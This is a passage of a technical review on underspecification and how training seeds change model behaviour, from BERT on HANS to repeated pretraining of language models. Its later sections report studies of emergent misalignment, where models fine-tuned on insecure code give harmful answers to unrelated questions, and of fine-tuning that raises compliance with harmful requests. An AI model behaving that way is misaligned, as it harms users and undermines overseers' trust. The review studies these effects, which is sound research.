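Zhou and colleagues present one pair of HANS examples as highly correlated, with a covariance of 0.278 when a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. This is the largest value possible with ten runs, and it means that five runs got both examples right and the other five got both wrong. With about 450 million pairs and only ten runs, some perfect matches are bound to occur by chance. Their map of correlations between examples is better evidence, because it has clear blocks that correspond to the templates.

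Accuracy can be unstable within a single run as well as across seeds. Zhou and colleagues saved each model every 500 training steps and found that accuracy on the generated number questions could change dramatically from one saved version to the next, while accuracy on MNLI changed smoothly. Two runs may therefore differ partly because training happened to stop at a good moment for one and a bad moment for the other.

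Zhou and colleagues tested whether better stopping would help. They used 80 per cent of each stress test to choose the best saved version of each run, then tested that version on the remaining 20 per cent. On HANS, this raised average accuracy from 61.6 to 64.3 per cent, but the standard deviation between runs barely fell, from 1.57 to 1.51 points. The standard deviation fell from 3.49 to 2.64 on the generated number questions and rose from 0.88 to 2.70 on a test of misleading word overlap. They conclude that different seeds produce models that perform differently on these tests, and that careful selection is unlikely to remove the difference. They agree with D'Amour and colleagues on this.

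### When both kinds of failure occur together

The journal version of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* calls underspecification a "distinct failure mode" from a structural mismatch between training and deployment. But one pipeline can easily have both problems.

A small extension of the two-feature model contains both. Let the right answer be A + B, where A and B are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Feature 1 is A. In the training data, feature 2 is a copy of A and feature 3 is B. Held-out error is zero only if the weight on feature 3 is 1 and the weights on features 1 and 2 add up to 1. Gradient descent meets both conditions and, as before, leaves the difference d between the first two weights at its initial value.

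Suppose that in deployment feature 2 is always zero and feature 3 is random noise with variance 1, unrelated to the answer. The mean squared error of a run is then

2 + ((1 − d)/2)².

Runs with d equal to 1, 0 and −1 have errors of 2, 2.25 and 3. The differences come from underspecification, because the training data did not determine how to divide the weight between feature 1 and its copy. All three runs share an error of at least 2. No predictor can recover B in deployment, which adds 1, and every run responds to the noise in feature 3, which adds another 1. The error from feature 3 comes from a structural conflict. A predictor that ignored that feature would avoid this error but would have a held-out error of 1, and the engineers would reject it in favour of runs with no held-out error.

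The rise in average error from 0 to 2.25 does not show how much came from missing information, from the structural conflict or from reliance on the copy. A fall in average performance is therefore not evidence of underspecification by itself. Comparing runs isolates one part of the rise, because when the data and everything else in the pipeline stay the same, runs can differ only because of something the pipeline left open. As in the original two-feature model, though, the comparison would reveal nothing if every run started from zero.

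In Zhou and colleagues' results, average accuracy is only weakly related to the spread between runs. The table gives mean accuracy over ten runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. ESIM is an older kind of network, and the others are pretrained language models.

| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | Generated number questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 77.4 (0.32) | 49.9 (0.15) | 21.0 (1.00) |
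| BERT-base | 84.7 (0.24) | 62.3 (1.51) | 39.0 (3.76) |
| BERT-large | 86.6 (0.17) | 72.4 (1.78) | 49.6 (4.20) |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0 (0.17) | 75.9 (0.99) | 61.3 (5.25) |

ESIM varies by far the least between runs on HANS, but only because every run does about as well as a model that always answers "yes, it follows". The pretrained models do much better on average and vary much more. On the number questions, both the average and the spread rise with each row. Runs can differ in a skill only if at least some of them acquire it. An engineer who chose a pipeline for its stability between seeds would choose the worst one here.

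The BERT runs that all failed on passives could be at the same early stage. Alternatively, accepting such inferences might lower held-out error on MNLI, which would make the failure a structural conflict. More seeds are unlikely to settle this, since a hundred runs have already failed in the same way. McCoy and colleagues suggest training on data that represent more kinds of sentence, which would help here. If a model trained on extra passive sentences handled them correctly and still matched the other runs on ordinary MNLI examples, the original data must have allowed a better predictor that none of the hundred runs found.

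## Can ensemble disagreement or loss geometry reveal deployment instability in advance?

A stress test can only expose differences between runs that somebody thought to test for. Engineers would rather get a warning from what they already have before deployment: the training data, the trained weights and perhaps some unlabelled inputs from the deployment setting. Researchers have tried to predict instability from the shape of the loss surface and from disagreement between runs. Both approaches work in some settings, but neither reliably exposes a failure that all the runs share.

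### Basins and the word-overlap shortcut

The best evidence that loss geometry can reveal deployment instability comes from the 100 BERT fine-tunings that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja and colleagues took the five runs that best resisted the word-overlap shortcut and the five that resisted it least. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples along straight lines between the runs' weights. The loss stayed low between runs in the same group, but lines between the groups tended to cross a barrier of higher loss.

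To sort all 100 runs, they needed a distance between any two. The barrier compares the line only with its two ends, so it can miss a ridge. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on a line is 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. No point is higher than the ends, so the barrier is zero, yet a ridge of 0.1 separates two low points. The convexity gap is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line:

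CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max of B(θ, θ′) over all points θ and θ′ on the line from θ_A to θ_B.

Here B is the barrier defined earlier. In the example, the convexity gap is 0.1.

A standard clustering method then split the runs into a group of 88 and a group of 12. Juneja and colleagues did the same for BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The stress test reorders the words of a question, which may change its meaning. The table gives each group's mean score, with the standard deviation in brackets. The F1 score penalizes both missed duplicates and false ones.

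| Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy (%) | 84.4 (0.2) | 83.9 (0.2) |
| HANS word overlap, accuracy (%) | 30.1 (11.0) | 9.6 (3.3) |
| Quora questions, F1 (%) | 87.9 (0.1) | 87.2 (0.2) |
| Reordered questions, F1 (%) | 43.6 (0.5) | 42.4 (0.4) |

The basin does predict reliance on word overlap, but the groups also differ in held-out accuracy, as Juneja and colleagues acknowledge. Based on the figures in the table, group membership accounts for about 30 per cent of the variance in HANS accuracy and roughly 40 per cent of the variance in MNLI accuracy, though rounding makes the MNLI estimate uncertain. Juneja and colleagues respond that all 12 runs in the smaller group are at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger group's mean on HANS, compared with at least 1.0 on MNLI.

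That reply fails for the paraphrase task, where every run in the smaller group is at least 5 standard deviations below the larger group's mean on ordinary questions but only 0.6 below it on reordered ones. An engineer could have used held-out scores to separate the two groups without looking at the loss surface.

Juneja and colleagues also tested sharpness, the opposite of the flatness that Wilson associates with good fits. Sharpness predicted HANS accuracy much less well than a run's position relative to the two groups did. The convexity gap also did better than the plain barrier. Its correlation with HANS accuracy was −0.65 even with half the test examples, compared with −0.49 for the barrier. However, the ordinary distance between two runs' weights also sorted the runs well, so it is unclear how much the loss surface adds.

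Even with a clean split, engineers would not know which group to keep. The larger group relies less on word overlap but tends to use a different shortcut, treating a sentence as if it implied any clause or phrase inside it. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 runs was separated from the rest. That run had the best score on sentences from new sources, so discarding it as an outlier would have been a mistake.

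The pattern also depends on the training pipeline. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, showed no clear groups. Training BERT's final layer before the rest of the network also removed the strong grouping but only slightly changed the spread of HANS scores. Runs can therefore differ on HANS without falling into separate basins.

### What a barrier implies

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if a loss barrier remains on the straight line between them after allowing for symmetries such as reordering neurons. Networks count as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both networks' loss unaffected, so two networks are dissimilar if, for example, random backgrounds raise the loss of only one.

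In one experiment, researchers added a small box to each CIFAR-10 photograph, whose position indicated the label. A ResNet-18 trained on these images relied on the box, and its accuracy fell substantially when the box was moved at random. Another ResNet-18, trained without boxes, was unaffected. A curved path of low loss joined the two networks in weight space, but loss rose along the straight line between them, even after one network's neurons were reordered to match the other's.

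These networks learned from different data, so the experiment does not show how often two seeds of one pipeline differ in this way. A barrier between two solutions may be a reason to look for different mechanisms, but the absence of a barrier does not show that the mechanisms are the same. Solutions of the two-feature model have no barrier between them even when they rely on different features.

Lubana and colleagues also warn that ordinary fine-tuning may leave a shortcut in place, because a fine-tuned network usually stays linearly connected to the original. Their experiments support this warning, and it may well be right, but it does not follow from the one-way claim.

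Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that networks trained from different seeds can have similar loss on familiar images and very different loss on unfamiliar ones. This matters for detectors meant to flag unfamiliar inputs. When set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, a detector called RankFeat also accepted between 47 and 85 per cent of unfamiliar ones across five runs of one architecture.

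That range is not typical. Five DenseNet-121 networks had ImageNet accuracies between 74.25 and 74.46 per cent. With a simpler detector, based on the probability of the most likely class, they wrongly accepted between 56 and 61 per cent of one collection of nature photographs. Fang and colleagues use pictures of the loss surface to illustrate differences between runs, not to predict which run will detect best. Their remedy is to average several networks.

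### Agreement-on-the-line

Labels for a deployment test are often harder to get than raw inputs. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to estimate accuracy on shifted data without labels. It builds on a finding by Miller and colleagues that, for many kinds of shift, a network's accuracy on the shifted data is almost a linear function of its held-out accuracy. The relationship is closest to linear after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1.

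Baek and colleagues discovered that when accuracy follows such a line, the agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same one. This gives a simple procedure:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on held-out data and on unlabelled deployment inputs.
2. Apply the probit transformation to these rates and fit a line, with slope a and intercept b.
3. Estimate each network's deployment accuracy from probit(deployment accuracy) = a · probit(held-out accuracy) + b.

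For CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 95 per cent held-out accuracy has a probit value of 1.645. The line maps this to 1.205, which gives an estimated accuracy of 88.6 per cent on CIFAR-10.1. The line through the networks' actual accuracies gives 87.9 per cent, a difference of only 0.7 percentage points.

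A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others. Its estimates were off by an average of 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.3 points on satellite images from other times and places. The errors were larger on tissue slides from a different laboratory (5.5 points) and photographs from wildlife cameras (5.0 points). On both of these shifts, neither accuracy nor agreement closely followed a line. Engineers can check how well agreement fits a line without any labels, so a poor fit gives them some warning that the estimate is unreliable.

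This is also a rough test for deployment instability. If accuracy on shifted data is nearly a function of held-out accuracy, networks with equal held-out accuracy must do about equally well after the shift. On the tissue slides, networks with the same held-out accuracy differed widely in accuracy after the shift, but they had many different architectures as well as different seeds.

The test is too coarse to rule out instability between seeds. Suppose accuracy on shifted data has a standard deviation of 10 points across a varied collection of networks, and a line explains 99 per cent of the variance. The remaining scatter still has a standard deviation of 1 point, about four times the standard deviation Jordan found between ImageNet runs tested on sketches. The simple procedure above cannot separate such runs, because it gives the same estimate to any two networks with equal held-out accuracy.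 It also estimates only average accuracy, so it can miss a systematic difference that affects only a few inputs.

A straight agreement line can also mislead. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested the method on pretrained models with light fine-tuning. One experiment trained only a final linear layer on top of CLIP, a pretrained image model that was kept fixed. When runs differed only in the order or choice of training examples, they agreed almost as often on shifted images as on ordinary ones. The agreement line was straight but much too close to the diagonal to show how far accuracy had fallen. Starting the final layer from different random weights in each run brought the agreement line close to the accuracy line.

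The table gives the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the true score. The language models in the last two columns had all their weights fine-tuned.

| What differs between runs | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions about Amazon reviews | Sentence pairs from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the final layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 11.7 |
| Order of the data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 15.4 |
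| Choice of training examples | 35.9 | 16.2 | 15.5 |

The paper does not explain why the starting weights matter so much, but the two-feature model suggests a possible reason. In that model, training never changes the difference d between the weights, whatever the order of the data, so only the starting weights can make runs differ. With CLIP's features, training may also barely change the weights along some directions.

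The two-feature model also shows why the amount of disagreement is a poor guide to the amount of error. When feature 2 is zero in deployment, the mean squared difference between two runs' outputs is s², where s is the standard deviation of the starting weights. Raising s from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the disagreement by 100, while the runs' average error roughly triples, from 0.255 to 0.75. Engineers can get almost any amount of disagreement by choosing s, but the disagreement doesn't measure the average predictor's error, which is 0.25 for every s.

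*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) analyses a theoretical model in which the numbers of examples, inputs and features all grow together. When disagreement follows a line in this model, the line has the same slope as the line for error but may have a different intercept, so an error estimate based on disagreement could be consistently too high or too low.

### Flat directions around one network

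Madras and colleagues look for underspecification without training a second network. Their method, local ensembles, searches for small changes to the weights that would change a prediction but barely change the training loss. It has three steps:

1. Find the m directions in weight space along which the training loss curves most sharply.
2. For a new input, calculate the gradient of the prediction, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight.
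3. Remove the part of the gradient that lies along the m sharp directions. The length of what is left is the underspecification score.

To a first approximation, the score is proportional to how much the prediction would vary if the weights moved at random along the remaining, flatter directions.

In the two-feature model, the loss stays the same when one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount. The score for an input with features x₁ and x₂ is |x₁ − x₂|/√2. It is zero on all held-out data, where the features are equal, and |x₁|/√2 when feature 2 drops to zero in deployment. The method therefore flags the dangerous inputs even for the pipeline that starts every run from zero, where comparing a hundred seeds would show no disagreement.

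However, local ensembles can't detect a structural conflict. If feature 1 is noisy and feature 2 is exact in training, the loss curves upwards in every direction away from the solution. With enough noise, both directions count as sharp, so the score is zero even though every run will fail when feature 2 is disconnected.

On four small tabular datasets, Madras and colleagues found correlations of 0.50 to 0.87 between the scores and the spread of predictions among 20 networks trained from different seeds. They also made a harder test from photographs of celebrities. Each training set contained only images in which a label matched an irrelevant attribute, so that, for instance, all the men wore glasses and none of the women did. The task was to recognise new images that broke this pattern. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing. One version of the method uses the gradient of the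 prediction, as described above, and another uses the gradient of the loss.

| Label and matching attribute | Low confidence of one network | Local ensemble (loss) | Local ensemble (prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, eyeglasses | 0.738 | 0.770 | 0.364 |
| Male, hat | 0.677 | 0.684 | 0.544 |
| Attractive, eyeglasses | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.519 |
| Attractive, hat | 0.433 | 0.456 | 0.582 |

The loss version is hardly better than checking the network's confidence. Abe and colleagues found much the same for disagreement within full ensembles. The prediction version does better for one label and worse for the other, and engineers would not know in advance which version to use. Madras and colleagues accept that their method cannot replace a full ensemble, because it explores only the neighbourhood of one solution.

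### Shortcuts that every run shares

Training with different seeds samples only the predictors that the pipeline tends to return. If a hundred runs all rely on the same feature, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of further runs would rely on a different one. But a predictor that relies on another feature may still fit the data equally well.

Besides their example with digits and photographs, Shah and colleagues found that networks can prefer a simple feature even when it predicts the label less well than others. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. In one synthetic dataset, the simple feature needed one piece and was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so a network using it alone could be right at most 95 per cent of the time. The networks relied only on this feature, even though each of the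 others, which needed four pieces, predicted the label perfectly.

Nobody knows how often this happens with natural data, partly because it is hard to say what counts as a feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets for this reason, and they give a rigorous definition for these networks. The BERT runs that all failed on passives may be a natural example.

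### Forcing models to differ

If the pipeline never returns the alternatives, engineers can change it so that it does. Suppose they train two versions of the two-feature model together, with weights (w₁, w₂) and (v₁, v₂), and require both to fit the training data and their weight vectors to be perpendicular (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ = 0). Many pairs meet these conditions, but the pair with the smallest weights is (1, 0) and (0, 1). One model uses only feature 1, and the other uses only feature 2, the copy.

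The original pipeline, started from zero, gave identical models with a deployment error of 0.25. The new pipeline gave one model with no error and another with an error of 1. These two models disagree whenever feature 2 is disconnected and feature 1 is not zero. One labelled example of this kind is enough to choose between them.

Perpendicular weights are only weak evidence that two large networks compute different functions, so a method for finding different predictors has to make the functions themselves differ. Teney and colleagues did this with a penalty on similarity. DivDis trains several classifiers to fit the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled inputs from deployment, then uses a few labels to choose one.

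Lubana and colleagues propose a related method based on loss geometry. They fine-tune a network so that it is no longer linearly connected to the original, aiming to change which attributes it uses. On synthetic datasets, the method reduced reliance on misleading attributes more than several recent alternatives did.

Abe and colleagues found that forcing members to differ made their ensembles of large networks worse. That matters less here, because the aim is to find one good model rather than average them all. But choosing that model still requires labels from deployment or knowledge of which features will keep working. These methods also don't help in a structural conflict, because no alternative model fits the training data as well.

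Engineers can measure agreement without labels, but they cannot infer success from it. The table gives a case for each combination, where "works" means that performance roughly matches or exceeds the held-out test result.

| | Works in deployment or on a stress test | Fails in deployment or on a stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs mostly agree | McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs on the true inferences in HANS: every run accepts at least 93 per cent, although the word-overlap shortcut alone would give the right answer | The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on digits and photographs: they all follow the digit, and accuracy falls to chance when the digits no longer match the labels |
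| Runs often disagree | ResNet-18 networks on new photographs like those in ImageNet: Summers and Dinneen's runs disagree on about 21 per cent of images, but Jordan's runs have almost the same true accuracy | The same BERT runs on false inferences with subject and object swapped: accuracy ranges from 0 to 66 per cent, with a mean of 19 |

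## How far does training determine large language models?

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments saw each training example many times, and many of them fitted every example. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a large language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, but it sees most of that text only once or a few times. The Pythia models, a public research series, trained for 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens at each step, or about 300 billion tokens in total. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for the size of the whole dataset.

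A model trained this way does not fit its training set perfectly, so neither the choice among perfect fits nor the double descent peak that can come with it matters much here. Enough text might even seem to determine the predictor completely. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) notes that language models that matched the true distribution of text exactly would all be the same predictor.

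But this argument only covers contexts that occur in the text, and the loss gives rare ones very little weight. Suppose one context in a million is of a certain kind, and one run gives the right token in those contexts 150 times less probability than another run. Its loss on them is about 5 higher, but its average loss is only 0.000005 higher, which is too small a difference to notice when comparing the two runs' losses.

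Pretraining is also expensive. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the series, estimates that pretraining with 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars, which it calls "ruinously expensive". Developers therefore tend to pretrain a model once and fine-tune it into many products. If the pretraining seed affected some behaviour, all of these products could inherit it, and comparing them would not reveal that another seed would have given a different result.

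### Pretraining, fine-tuning and sampling

A language model's answers can vary because of the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed, or the random sampling of its output. Variation from sampling is not a sign of underdetermination, because one predictor can answer the same question in different ways. The model returns probabilities, and the software usually draws each token at random from them. At a setting called temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which removes nearly all of this variation.

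Sampling alone can change a model's score substantially on a small test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. One test, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions. If the answers to different questions are independent, the standard deviation on 30 questions cannot exceed 9.1 points, so the 15-point figure may be a range rather than a standard deviation. A gap of a few points between two models on such a test is weak evidence that one is better.

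*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) isolated the effect of the fine-tuning seed by always choosing the most probable token. Scores still varied between runs by about twice the error bar that researchers usually report. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each model five times on each dataset and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning made every model more harmful, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

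Such experiments start from a single pretrained model, so they can't show what another pretraining run would have changed. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 67.2 to 69.2 per cent across three runs, but warns that this spread does not measure variation in the full pipeline, because the runs shared the result of two earlier training stages.

### Repeated pretraining

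Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds. On top of each model they trained five small classifiers to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was fairly stable across pretraining seeds, at 62.6 per cent give or take 1.2 points. But the correlation between a model's choices and the real share of women in 60 occupations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Differences among the five classifiers caused some of this variation, but the pretraining seed caused a large part of it.

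They then trained each model further on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, but the correlations for individual models still ranged from 0 to 0.4. Better data can reduce a fault that all the runs share and still leave large differences between them.

BERT is a small model that fills in missing words. Van der Wal and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that predict the next token, as current chatbots do. They trained nine new Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights), and added the original one, for ten seeds per size. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers varied much more. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was about 0.5. At that level, two runs choose the same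 answer to a question with four equally popular options about 62 per cent of the time. These models are weak, so much of the disagreement is probably ordinary error.

Two of the 50 runs, both among the largest models, did clearly worse than the others of their size. Their loss had jumped suddenly during training, so an engineer could have spotted the problem without a stress test. Van der Wal and colleagues also found large variation in gender bias, but they suspect that unreliable tests explain most of it.

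Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran the largest repeated pretraining experiment described here, in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the starting weights. The table gives their final scores on six tests. The last column, calculated from the mean score and the number of questions, is the largest standard deviation possible if a model's errors on different questions are independent.

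| Test | Questions | Mean score (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Maximum if errors are independent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 2.53 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| AGIEval (entrance exams) | 2,546 | 23.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
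| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

On the first four tests, the differences between seeds could be chance, as they mostly were for Jordan's image networks. The spread exceeds the maximum only on the last two, where the models did little better than guessing. With ten runs, that could also be chance, but the MMLU result has a plausible cause. MMLU asks for the letter of the right option, and a model that has not learned this format may favour one letter, which would make its errors on many questions correlated. When Madaan and colleagues scored the text of each option instead, the mean rose to 37.5 per cent and the standard deviation fell to 0.12 points.

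Smaller models can be less stable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy varied greatly among eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even with the data order fixed, although accuracy on HellaSwag was again relatively stable. Results also differ between two papers on pre-pretraining, in which a model first trains on artificial data. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found unexpectedly high variance among three runs of identical set-ups, including models with 154 million parameters. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that the method's effect on every category of task kept the same direction across three seeds at 3 billion parameters. The set-ups differ in more than size, so the contrast is only suggestive.

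Fehlauer and colleagues compared the probabilities themselves, using five of the ten Pythia seeds at each size. Late in training, predictions from different seeds slowly became more alike for the larger models, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. Agreement was much better on common tokens than on rare ones. On rare tokens, the runs ended less alike than before training, but untrained models are alike only because they all give every token nearly the same probability. The gap between common and rare tokens is more informative, and it fits the arithmetic above, since training pushes hardest for agreement where there is plenty of text.

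### Averages that hide two kinds of model

An average score can hide the fact that some training runs produce an ability and others don't. If seven runs in ten are always right on a task and three are always wrong, the average is 70 per cent, even though each run scores either 100 or 0 per cent.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found splits of this kind by training far more runs than usual. In one experiment, they trained small language models to turn statements into questions. English does this by moving the main auxiliary verb to the front, so that "the dog that can swim will bark" becomes "will the dog that can swim bark?" A model could instead move the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules gave the right answer on every question in the training data, just as feature 1 and its copy did in the two-feature model. The test used sentences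 on which the rules give different answers.

Across 80 seeds, three-layer models mostly scored around 70 per cent and followed neither rule consistently. Six-layer models split into two groups, with most scoring 100 per cent and some scoring 0. Making the models larger exposed this difference between seeds because the smaller models could not learn either rule properly.

A second experiment used Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained models. Zhao and colleagues gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights, then trained the whole model on news text mixed with 10 per cent MMLU questions. They did this 80 times. With half a billion parameters, the runs fell into two groups by accuracy on MMLU. One group scored near 0 per cent because it failed to answer in the required format, and the other scored at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The loss on these questions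 also formed two groups, so the split was not an artefact of counting answers as right or wrong. But the distribution of overall training loss across runs had a single peak. With 1.5 billion parameters, all the runs learned the format.

The Qwen result is weaker evidence about pretraining, because most of each model's starting weights were the same in all 80 runs. Anyone who tried a few MMLU questions would also notice a model that cannot answer them in the right format. The grammar experiment is closer to what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification, because ordinary held-out questions would not distinguish the two groups.

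The random seed can also affect when in training a model acquires an ability. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave the Pythia models a list of numbers followed by most of the same list again, and checked whether they predicted the next number. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned it, but at different points in training. The ability appeared abruptly, when a few attention heads learned which tokens to attend to. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before this point gave it most of the ability.

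Ten successes out of ten are still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. Most studies of large models use only two to five seeds, which makes it easy to miss a split between runs. If 80 per cent of runs learn a rule and the rest do not, three runs will all have the same outcome 52 per cent of the time.

### Narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on narrow data leaves open how broadly a model should generalize from it. If every example shows an assistant writing insecure code, the data fit both an assistant that is otherwise harmless and one that is malicious in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o fine-tuned on such code sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

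In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with two fine-tuning seeds each. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had another model score both versions' completions of 240 unrelated prompts. The table gives the gap between the two versions' scores for the five models that showed a significant effect with at least one seed. A larger gap means the insecure code did more harm.

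| Model | Parameters (billions) | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Schreiber and Goldstein describe the effect in the last three models as inconsistent. The inconsistency doesn't establish that the seeds really differ, because a result can narrowly reach significance with one seed and narrowly miss it with another. Seed 200 also gave the larger gap in all five models. If the seeds had unrelated effects in different models, the same seed would give the larger gap in all five only one time in 16. This pattern could be a coincidence, or the seed may have put the training examples in the same order for every model.

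The timing of misalignment also varied between seeds. Qwen3-235B stayed free of significant misalignment until after step 24 of 40 with one seed, but only until step 12 with the other. A stopping point that was safe with one seed could therefore be too late with another.

Other experiments suggest that the seed matters less than the rest of the pipeline. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. After fine-tuning on insecure code, a Qwen2.5 chat model gave misaligned answers 3.41 per cent of the time with LoRA and 0.34 per cent with full fine-tuning, and the difference held in all four seeds. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o three times on each of several sets of bad advice and found broad misalignment across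 subjects.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) looked more directly for underspecification. It varied the learning schedule to find a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. This failed search cannot rule out such solutions, but it suggests that they are hard to reach by ordinary changes to training.

The seed seems to affect the strength and timing of emergent misalignment, but nobody has yet shown a clean split like the one in the grammar experiment. Few studies could have detected one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used five seeds for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters but only one at 70 billion, because of the cost. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and 13 datasets with a single seed. For 12 of the datasets, it compares each misaligned model with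 a control trained from the same seed on harmless answers, and argues that training randomness cannot explain the difference. That conclusion is too confident, because a shared seed may not keep two runs comparable once their data differ. Summers and Dinneen's image networks drifted almost as far apart after a one-bit change as after a change of seed. Fine-tuning may amplify small changes less, but that needs testing.

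### Models from different developers

Some of the best evidence that training determines a great deal comes from models that different companies built separately. When two models both get a four-option question wrong, they would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time if they chose at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found much more agreement in some pairs. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) makes a similar claim in its title and warns of the consequences when one model checks another.

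An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. All 37 models got 160 of the questions wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 did. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to correlated errors, but a vote can also score lower than the best model because most of the voters are worse. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so the models' errors were far from identical.

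Agreement between developers' models tells us more about seeds than disagreement does. For any score, the variance across developers' models has two parts:

total variance = variance between the pipelines' averages + average variance between seeds of one pipeline.

Neither part can be negative, so if models from many developers nearly always give the same answer, different seeds of one developer's pipeline will usually give it too. But if the models differ, the cause may be their data, architecture, size or fine-tuning, and the seeds might make no difference. For example, finding that one company's model flatters users and another's does not tells an engineer nothing about what a new seed would do to either model.

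Even near-perfect agreement on a test is evidence only about the kinds of question it contains. If two runs behave differently on one prompt in 100,000, a test of 10,000 prompts drawn from ordinary use has less than a 10 per cent chance of including any of these prompts, while a product that answers 100 million prompts a day would receive about a thousand of them. Multiple-choice tests also restrict how a model can respond, so two models that pick the same options might still act differently when they write code or carry out a long task. As with agreement between seeds, the agreement may come from a shared inductive bias rather than from the data.

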